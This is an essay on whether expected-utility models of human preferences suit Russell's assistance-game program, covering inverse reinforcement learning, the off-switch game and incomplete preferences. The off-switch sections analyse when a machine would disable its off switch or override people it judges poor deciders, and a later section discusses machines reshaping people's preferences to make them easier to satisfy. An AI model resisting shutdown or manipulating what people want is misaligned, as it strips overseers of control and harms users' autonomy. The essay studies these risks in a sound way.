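# Whether Expected Utility Fits Human Preferences in the Provably Beneficial AI Program

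## What the program assumes about human preferences

Provably beneficial AI is a research program of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues, centred on the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. It aims to build a machine that serves people's preferences even though nobody has written them down for it. The program takes its mathematics from economics and decision theory, which represent a person's preferences as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Critics reply that people have no such stable function, because preferences change, some options have no ranking, and much of what people value consists of learned habits tied to particular contexts. How far these objections apply depends on what the program assumes.

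### Fixed objectives and the three principles

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply an objective and a machine counts as intelligent insofar as its actions are likely to achieve it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that this model works for Go but fails in the world at large, where people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives an example from deployed systems. Algorithms that select content for social media typically maximise clicks, and one way to get more clicks over the long run is to change the users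 into people whose clicks are easier to predict. More capability makes the problem worse, since a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to gather resources and to block anyone who might interfere.

Russell's replacement, which he sets out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), rests on three principles:

- The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
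- At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

"Behaviour" here includes choices, inaction, commands, requests, and even artefacts and social structures. "Preferences" has a technical meaning. In a passage in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he avoids the word "values" because it makes people think of moral dilemmas, when he means only how desirable things are, "from pizza to paradise". Elsewhere he defines a person's objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so on this account a person ranks whole courses that the future might take, and gambles among them.

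Uncertainty about the objective would change little by itself. If the machine could never get more evidence about the objective, it could average over the candidates and pursue the average as if it were fixed, as in the standard model. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the old model and the new as the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it operates. The program's results on deference, such as a machine's incentive to let a person switch it off, also depend on this flow.

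### Expected utility and its axioms

A utility function that only ranks outcomes is of little use to someone facing risk, who needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure this with a gamble. Suppose a person would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent. The lottery's expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the person is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of ¼·0 + ¾·1 = ¾. The same person should take the lottery if the chance of Cardiff is 80 per cent, and Bangkok if it is 70 per cent.

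The endpoints are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and every choice stays the same.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 when this procedure works for all lotteries at once. A person's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
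- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the person's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, that stays true when the same chance of some third option is mixed into both.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The person need not calculate anything or have any number in mind. Critics can dispute any of the axioms, but in the debate over Russell's program they mostly dispute completeness, because people seem to have preference gaps, which are pairs of options where they neither prefer one nor are indifferent.

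### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A machine cannot look up a person's utility function, so the program must infer preferences from behaviour. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour, and the machine learns behaviour that collects reward. In IRL, the machine observes behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal, and began by characterising all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. There are usually many, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so observation alone never identifies the person's reward function.

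The assumption that people behave optimally is also false. In Russell's example, someone loses a chess game through a blunder, and a machine that assumes the players are perfectly rational concludes that the loser wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs an error model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from their preferences. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or causal entropy maximisation. Roughly speaking, all three treat the person as an optimiser with some noise added.

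Boltzmann rationality is the most common of these in alignment research. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write the rule as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

which means that the probability of a choice c grows exponentially with its expected utility. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option.

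Suppose a machine using this rule starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses: that the person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, or the reverse. With β = 1, a tea-lover picks tea about 73 per cent of the time and a coffee-lover about 27 per cent. After seeing the person choose tea once, the machine should put the probability that the person is a tea-lover at about 73 per cent, and after a second such choice at 88 per cent. With β = 5, a single choice would raise it past 99 per cent. β therefore determines how much each choice changes the machine's estimate, and a machine that sets β too high will mistake slips for preferences.

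Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a setting that has the same role in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator moved across a grid, and the machine then had to act alone. They measured regret, the reward the machine lost compared with a machine given the true reward function. Regret was lowest at intermediate settings. A machine set to expect random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration, and one set to expect near-perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

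### The assistance game

IRL on its own does not yet describe a helpful machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to two flaws. A machine that adopted the rewards it inferred from a person's morning routine would want coffee for itself, when it ought to want the person to have coffee. And IRL casts the person as someone going about a task while the machine looks on, which leaves out explaining, demonstrating, asking questions and practising under guidance. Their answer is a game in which the person and the machine both act and share one payoff, the person's. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and Russell now calls it an assistance game. Its parts are:

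- a set of states, the conditions the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the machine;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which turns the state, the person's action, the machine's action and the preference parameter θ into a real number that both players receive;
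- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

At the start, the person observes θ and the machine does not. At every step, both see the state, act and collect the reward, and the machine updates its beliefs about θ from what the person did. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. A better-informed machine is more helpful, so the person benefits from acting in ways that reveal θ. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives this as the reason the name includes the word "cooperative".

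Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a game in which a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The machine starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the machine sees two staples, it can infer that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Since it will learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as though θ were exactly 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 75, rather than 50 of each, worth 50, or 90 paperclips, worth 15. Across all values of θ, the machine can expect to produce about 67 after seeing the person's move, compared with 50 from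 making 50 of each, its best choice without that information.

The same game shows why people should not always do what is best for them in the moment. At θ = 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, so making two staples is worth 1.02 to them and making one of each item is worth 1. But two staples would lead the machine to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to the person, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 at first to gain about 4 later. A machine that treated the first move as simply the option the person liked best would misinterpret it.

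In this basic version, the reward parameters θ are "static" in the formal definition, so only the state of the world changes. The person knows θ without error from the first step. θ also selects one complete payoff function. Once θ has a value, R gives a real number to every combination of state and actions, so any two combinations can be ranked or are tied. The machine may be very unsure which function is the right one, but every candidate it considers gives a complete ranking. Its prior therefore excludes the possibility that the person has no complete ranking.

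Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues including Russell, gives a way to solve the game without assuming the person is rational, and Russell lists variants for people who do not know their own preferences. The basic form is still in use. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), only the person observes θ, and the machine keeps a probability distribution over θ's possible values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change from round to round, but the person still observes each new value, and each value fixes a complete payoff function for its round.

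The game is narrower than expected utility theory in that it adds up rewards step by step, whereas a utility function can score a whole history at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that step-by-step rewards cannot easily express, for example, a wish to keep a promise unless each state records that someone made one. A modeller can fix this limit of the usual formalism by putting more information into the state. The completeness of R is harder to fix because it comes from using real numbers as payoffs.

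### Three claims in one

Arguments about the program often conflate three claims. The first is that people act, at least approximately, as expected-utility maximisers. The second is that a utility function can express what a person wants, however the person behaves. The third is that machines should choose by maximising expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise all three, and they state the first two together as a single thesis of the approach they oppose. But one of those two can be true while the other is false, as a famous pair of gambles shows.

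The French economist Maurice Allais devised what is now called the Allais paradox in the early 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, the person chooses between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, and the remaining tickets pay nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 chances of $2,500 in the second. No utility function over sums of money is consistent with both choices. If $0 has utility 0, preferring the certain sum requires that 0.34·u($2,400) be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the other preference requires the opposite.

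Perhaps these people are making a mistake that they would correct if somebody showed them the arithmetic. Then the behavioural claim is false, but the claim about form may still be true, because they could have a utility function and act against it. But perhaps they would stand by both choices because they think it is worse to end up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. In that case the utility function misdescribes their preferences. A defender can still answer that "nothing, after refusing a sure thing" is a different outcome from plain "nothing" and should have its own utility. Russell's definition allows this answer, since a complete future includes what the person turned down, but the answer makes completeness harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness is plausible when the options are much alike, such as investment portfolios, and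 doubtful when they are states of affairs of every kind, and complete futures are about as varied as options can be.

The program does not need people to behave as expected-utility maximisers, and Russell denies that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* supports him, treating it as long established that typical people do not conform to the theory. Framing effects and bad chess moves are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against his position. He does need an error model good enough to recover preferences from flawed behaviour. Where that model is the Boltzmann rule, the program still makes a weaker assumption about behaviour, that people take better options more often than worse ones.

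The three principles by themselves require only that the machine realise human preferences, so someone could accept them while thinking that those preferences are incomplete. The assistance game rules this out because it represents preferences with a utility function, which assigns a real number to every outcome for every θ. The theorems that might justify the word "provably" are about that game. Someone who rejects the utility function could therefore keep the principles, but would have to prove the results again without it.

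In its present form the program also needs the claim about machines, since the game defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward. Even *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from a machine that maximises the expected value of the person's utility. The claim about machines could fail even if the claim about form held. Someone might accept that a person has a utility function and still want the machine to be more cautious than an average allows, for instance by avoiding any action that would be terrible under some plausible θ. The claim about machines depends more heavily on the claim about form, because the quantity the machine averages is the person's own payoff. If the person has no ranking of some pair of futures that numbers could express, the machine has no payoff of theirs to average.

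## The case for a utility function the machine does not know

The strongest argument for the program starts from Russell's concession that people do not behave as expected-utility maximisers. He holds that a person can have a utility function but know it only partly and act on it poorly, and that a machine that treats the function as unknown can still serve that person.

### Preferences over whole lives

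In the passage from *Human Compatible* that Noema reprints, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict "which life that person would prefer". Each person would have a separate model, and its predictions would remain highly uncertain. He thinks it is reasonable to expect future systems to maintain billions of these models, since Facebook already kept more than two billion user profiles. Because the theory ranks whole lives, it doesn't require people to be selfish or to care mainly about pleasure, although the word "utility" suggests otherwise. Someone who turns down a better-paid job out of loyalty to colleagues need not be acting against their utility function, because the life they chose includes the loyalty as well as the lower salary.

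Ranking complete futures also helps with a problem from psychology. Daniel Kahneman distinguished the experiencing self, which feels each moment, from the remembering self, which judges the episode afterwards. The two can disagree about a ten-day mountain trek that is miserable for most of its length but that the walker treasures for decades. A utility function that only added up the walker's feelings during those ten days would rate the trek as a mistake. A ranking of complete futures can also include the decades of memory, so the walker can weigh them against the misery. But the definition does not settle whether the experiencing or the remembering self should do the weighing. If the walker desperately wants to be at home on day six but a year later would gladly go again, they have ranked the same trek in two ways, and a single fixed function can represent only one of them.

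Russell also limits what he needs the function for. He says he wants machines to bring him the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race. He argues that machines could settle most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and the survival of humanity is not a dilemma. A crude model of preferences might be enough to rule out extinction, which nearly everyone ranks near the bottom. But a capable assistant would also advise on many choices between these extremes, such as careers, marriages and places to live, where critics of the utility function find their best examples.

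### Error as a sign of limited computation

Russell developed a theory of human error long before the assistance game. Quanta Magazine traces it to his early years in California, when he concluded that full rationality is impossible for people and machines alike, because nobody can calculate which action now will lead to the best outcome trillions of actions later. His alternative standard was bounded optimality, which an agent meets if it runs the best program its hardware can run in the time it has. In 1991 he and Eric Wefald published a book along these lines, *Do the Right Thing: Studies in Limited Rationality*.

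Even a boundedly optimal agent makes mistakes. Someone who picks a poor mortgage after comparing three offers out of two hundred has not shown a preference for high interest. Russell adds that limited computation forces people to organise what they do in layers. A person writing an essay commits to the essay, then to the introduction, then to a sentence, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. They can drop any of these commitments if something more important comes up. At any moment a person is in the middle of several partly overlapping hierarchies of this kind. A machine that treated one keystroke as a choice between two complete futures would learn almost nothing from it, because it first has to work out what the person is writing and why.

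Treating people as boundedly optimal lets the program explain much inconsistent behaviour with one stable utility function and a limited search. This cannot show that the function exists, because bounded optimality assumes a measure of success and describes how well a limited agent can do by it. It also requires a much richer error model than the Boltzmann rule, one that includes how people plan. Russell told Quanta Magazine that people's behaviour is so far from rational that "it could be very hard to reconstruct our true underlying preferences".

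### The off-switch game

The reason that a machine with a fixed objective has to block interference extends to its own off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, investigated whether uncertainty about the objective takes that reason away. In their game the machine is considering some act whose utility to the person is U. It moves first and has three choices:

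- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the act and waiting. The person then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The machine's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but it has only a probability distribution over U. Suppose it assigns probability 0.6 to the act being worth +10 and probability 0.4 to its being worth −12. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6·10 − 0.4·12 = 1.2, compared with 0 for switching off. If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the act if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6. The gain of 4.8 over acting at once equals the expected harm that the person prevents, 0.4·12.

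If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6·0.9·10 − 0.4·0.1·12 = 4.92, still far more than the 1.2 from acting alone. With these beliefs, the person would have to err more than 44 per cent of the time before the machine did better by acting alone.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the machine grows more confident that the act is good:

| Probability that the act is worth +10 | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
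|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 4.92 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 7.98 |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 8.90 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the person never errs, deferring is never the worse choice, but it brings no gain if the machine is certain. When the person errs 10 per cent of the time, the machine does better not to defer once its confidence passes about 91.5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational person, the incentive to defer is never negative, and is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad. They also prove that a machine certain of U should defer only if the person is perfectly rational.

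For a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive exactly:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the act go ahead, π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises as the act gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The term with σ² is large when the machine is unsure and the person's decisions follow what is good for them. The term with |μ| is what the machine would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. If the person's decisions do not depend on U, π′ is zero and only the loss remains. Uncertainty therefore makes the machine defer only if it also believes that the person is a fairly good judge.

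Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Because the car is nearly sure what it should do and the child is a poor judge, it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, and the loss of deference is welcome. But the same formula applies to a machine that is wrongly sure of itself and rates competent adults as poor judges, which can happen when its model of the person is misspecified.

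Designers cannot make a machine both safe and useful by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds a machine for an unknown customer, and found that the machine was most useful when it was as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a machine that has little reason to accept correction and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

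*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a machine that estimates the person's utilities from signals the person sends. If the person is boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the machine to leave its off switch alone. At 99 per cent in the table above, for example, the machine is still uncertain but would override a person who errs 10 per cent of the time.

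Popular accounts tend to omit the condition that the person judges correctly. Quanta Magazine retells Russell's example of a machine deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room, whose value to the guest could be anywhere from −40 to +60. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. The magazine concludes that the machine will generally let the guest decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. This holds if she judges correctly. The game also leaves out other ways of learning about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and decide for itself whether to act.

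Russell claims several benefits for uncertainty besides deference. Under certain assumptions about its prior, a machine that solves an assistance game does not leave the person worse off in expectation. A machine that does not know whether people care about some feature of the world will generally leave it unchanged. Even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take actions that widen the person's options. Unlike a machine with a fixed objective, which gives no weight to anything the objective omits, an uncertain machine has to allow that the omitted thing may matter a great deal.

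### People who are still learning what they like

In the basic assistance game the person knows θ from the start, but real people often discover their tastes by trying things. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of someone rearranging a desk to see what works. A machine that takes each arrangement as a statement of preference will draw the wrong conclusions and miss the chance to suggest an arrangement the person would never have tried.

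A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial. A player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with an unknown average reward, and has to divide the pulls between exploring and sticking with the best arm so far. In the assistive version, a person suggests an arm, and the machine pulls that arm or a different one. Only the person sees the reward, so the machine has to work out which arm is best from the suggestions alone. Regret is the reward lost compared with pulling the best arm every time.

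A person who already knows the best arm and only occasionally suggests a different one is easy to help. The machine can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often, and the total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. The same policy can fail permanently with a person who is still learning. Suppose the person always suggests the arm that has done best so far, and a good arm happens to give no reward on its first few pulls. The person stops suggesting it, the machine counts more and more suggestions for the other arm, and the machine keeps pulling the worse arm forever. Chan and colleagues prove that in some bandits this happens with positive probability. They propose that the machine pull every arm from time to time, at a falling rate, so that the person sees a fair sample of each. The share of pulls that go to worse arms then falls towards zero, as long as the person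 suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other.

A person who learns poorly can still be easy to help. Someone who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" chooses the same arm again after a reward and switches at random after a failure. Playing alone, this person keeps abandoning good arms. But the machine can tell from each of the person's suggestions whether the last pull produced a reward, so it can in principle do as well as a player who sees every reward.

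Chan and colleagues tested the theory on simulated people in 50-round games with four arms, each of which paid 1 or 0. They trained one machine for each of five learning strategies, and another on the assumption that the person already knew the best arm but occasionally chose another by mistake. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person learns | Machine models the learning correctly | Machine assumes the person already knows |
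|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (a near-optimal strategy) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the correct model, the machine helped all four weaker learners. The small loss for the Gittins strategy came from the approximate training method, since a machine that simply obeyed would have lost nothing. When the machine assumed that the person already knew their own preferences, it did harm in four cases out of five. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies are simple rules and that nobody knows how closely real people follow them.

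The bandit model is a good answer to part of the objection that preferences are unstable. Each arm's chance of paying out is fixed, so a person's choices can shift from week to week as they learn, even though their rewards stay the same. This accounts for someone who discovers that they like opera, but not for someone who comes to like it because they kept going. In the bandit model, one arm is already the best before anybody pulls one, and the machine's experiments only help to reveal which. But where experience shapes taste, the machine's choice of what to show a person helps to determine what that person will want.

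*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk as cumulative prospect theory describes. That theory, which Kahneman developed with Amos Tversky, holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. In this version the machine can observe the rewards, and in a brief evaluation, a machine informed of the risk aversion removed its effect and made more rational choices. As with the Allais paradox, whether people would want this help depends on whether their caution is a mistake.

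### A test with 10^400 possible goals

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, usually with about ten possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) moved to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The plan is θ, which has more than 10^400 possible values. The pair gains a point for each block placed or broken correctly and loses a point for each one placed or broken incorrectly.

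An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues then built AssistanceZero, which separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next move from what has happened so far. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible actions. In tests with a simulated builder, the new assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The builder's own actions fell from 200 to 158, and the finished share of the house rose from 71 to 80 per cent.

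Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a study with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it would infer the right height and break the other blocks above it.

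The assistants' performance depended heavily on the human model used to train them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality and another that aims at the best possible play. These two predicted real people's actions badly and built far too fast, finishing around 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, when people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with them did worst. The best results came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players, recorded in 18 sessions with five people. This is evidence that the program can do without the crude error models its critics attack, at least where researchers can record people doing the task.

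The study greatly weakens the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve at any realistic size, but it does not test the form of human preferences. Participants could display the plan as a transparent outline in the game, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The plan never changed, and one can rank any two half-built houses by counting correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues want to apply the method to language models, with chat messages as the actions and a written description of the user's task as θ. A user who is still deciding what to ask for would be a harder test of the theory than a participant with a finished plan.

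Two papers from July 2026 took up the computational problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which the person's first action, if both sides reason about what it communicates, settles the machine's uncertainty in a single step, which makes an exact solution to the whole game practical. The test was again a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Russell co-wrote, gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated games in which θ can change every round. Its benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The pair's average shortfall against that benchmark goes to zero as the rounds accumulate, and, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction. The guarantee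 assumes that the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm.

### What Russell leaves open

The guarantee for changing preferences also requires the whole sequence of θ values to be fixed before play begins, so nothing the machine does can affect what the person will want next. But people's preferences do respond to what happens to them, including what machines do. For the case where each new preference can depend on earlier rounds, the paper proves that there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance.

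Russell calls this the plasticity of human preferences and lists it among the program's open problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* divides it in two. The philosophical problem is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time. The practical problem is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

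Russell finds it hard to explain how a change of preferences could be rational. If I want my life to go a certain way, letting my preferences change makes that less likely. Yet he cannot treat such changes as mere faults, because newborn infants lack the rich preferences of adults and must acquire them somehow. He suspects that people acquire some of them through a process like inverse reinforcement learning, in which a child adopts preferences that would explain the behavior of the people around it. Because preferences change, a machine that serves a person for many years must choose which version of the person to help. Writing in 2022, Russell gives the options as the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time.

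The practical problem follows from the first of Russell's three principles. A machine that aims to realise human preferences as fully as possible can succeed by changing the world, but also by gradually changing what people want. Russell compares this danger to the way culture and propaganda already shape people to comply with existing power structures. Making the machine uncertain about θ does not remove the incentive, because a person who comes to want what is easy to provide may also become easier to predict.

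One direction he has suggested is for machines to learn people's meta-preferences, which he described to Quanta Magazine as preferences about which "preference-change processes might be acceptable or unacceptable". For instance, someone might accept changes that come from education or new friendships but reject those that come from a feed built to keep them clicking. However, upbringing and experience also shape meta-preferences, and a machine that can influence what people want may be able to influence these as well.

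## Choices that people cannot rank

Even if a person's preferences never changed, the assistance game would still require that person to have a complete ranking of outcomes. Other methods share this requirement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that models of preference usually assume each person can rank all possible outcomes, and that the same approach underlies common ways of training language models on human feedback. A critic can accept everything Russell says about error and learning and still object that, for some pairs of futures, the person has no preference that a machine could discover.

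### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a nurse has two job offers. Job A is at the hospital in her home town and pays €40,000 a year. Job B is on a research project abroad. She has visited both places and asked every question she can think of, and she prefers neither. The jobs might be equally good for her, which we can test by improving one slightly. Let A+ be the hospital job with €500 more pay. She prefers A+ to A, so if A and B were equally good, she would also prefer A+ to B. But she is still undecided between A+ and B. A and B are therefore not equally good for her, and since she prefers neither, she has a preference gap.

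In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz made this pattern his test for values that cannot be ranked. The test assumes that a person who prefers A+ to A, and is indifferent between A and B, also prefers A+ to B. People break this rule when differences are too small to notice, such as one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. That exception doesn't apply to the nurse, because she notices the €500 and prefers A+ to A.

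No value of β lets the Boltzmann rule fit her choices. Suppose she would take A over B half the time. The rule then gives the two jobs equal utility, so it predicts that she would choose A+ over B exactly as often as A+ over A. But she would choose A+ over A almost every time, and A+ over B about half the time. A defender of the rule can add more noise when the options are very different from each other, and a single utility function will then fit her choices again. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether she hesitates because her choices are noisy or because she has no ranking.

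The reply that best suits Russell's position is that someone who cannot rank two careers has a ranking but does not know it. This is often plausible for careers, since nobody can foresee a whole life abroad. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, answers with a case that leaves much less to find out. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and likes neither better, and does not prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea to the coffee either. It is hard to say what this person could still not know about their own taste.

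John Broome gives another explanation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), where he suggests that "better than" may be vague in the way that "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that B is better than A+. This would undermine the claim that the nurse definitely lacks a ranking. But it would not help the assistance game much, because a vague ranking still leaves no exact number for the machine to find.

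### Parity and values without a common scale

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that such options can still be compared, because two things can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and the small-improvement argument rules out a tie. She then imagines Talentlessi, a very bad artist who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and supposes that he improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. That premise is the weak point, because many small changes can together make a difference that no single one seems to make, just as adding enough coins makes a poor person rich.

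Parity would change what a machine can learn from a choice. Chang holds that a person facing options on a par can commit to one of them, and that the commitment gives them a reason they did not have before. If the nurse settles on the hospital in this way, she forms a preference by deciding. A machine that took her choice as evidence of an earlier preference would be wrong, although it might still predict her later choices well.

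Raz thinks that refusing some comparisons is part of valuing something. Most people would be insulted by an offer of money to give up a friend, and would not work out a price. According to Raz, a person willing to make that trade would not be capable of real friendship. People who refuse it are not treating friendship and money as quantities of the same thing. Their refusal doesn't imply that friendship outranks every sum of money, since people do move away from their friends for better-paid jobs.

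In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson explains why a common scale might be missing. People value things in different ways: they love their children, respect strangers, admire works of art and use tools. Each attitude has its own standards, and comparing things by overall value often has no practical point. A parent who has to choose between a child's school play and a colleague's funeral can decide by asking what they owe to each person, without first measuring how much good each event contains.

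For Chang, a model of the person must include a relation that a single number cannot express. For Raz and Anderson, even a model that predicted every choice would leave out something important, because it would represent a refusal to trade as a very high price. Defenders of utility functions can answer that a machine only needs to act well, and that a very high price leads to the same actions as a refusal. But if an offer exceeded that price, the machine would accept a trade that the person would refuse.

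### Utility theory without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who, given two options, can neither state a preference nor call them equally desirable. The mathematician Robert Aumann took up this idea in *Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He considered several of the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but wrote of completeness that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

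Aumann dropped completeness and kept axioms similar to the others. He showed that there is still a utility function that agrees with every preference the person has. It ranks too much, though, because it also puts the pairs that the person leaves unranked in some order. Later economists avoided this by using a set of functions. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, state the resulting rule as

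p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where U is the set of utility functions and p ≽ q means that the person likes p at least as much as q. If the functions disagree about a pair, the person has a gap there.

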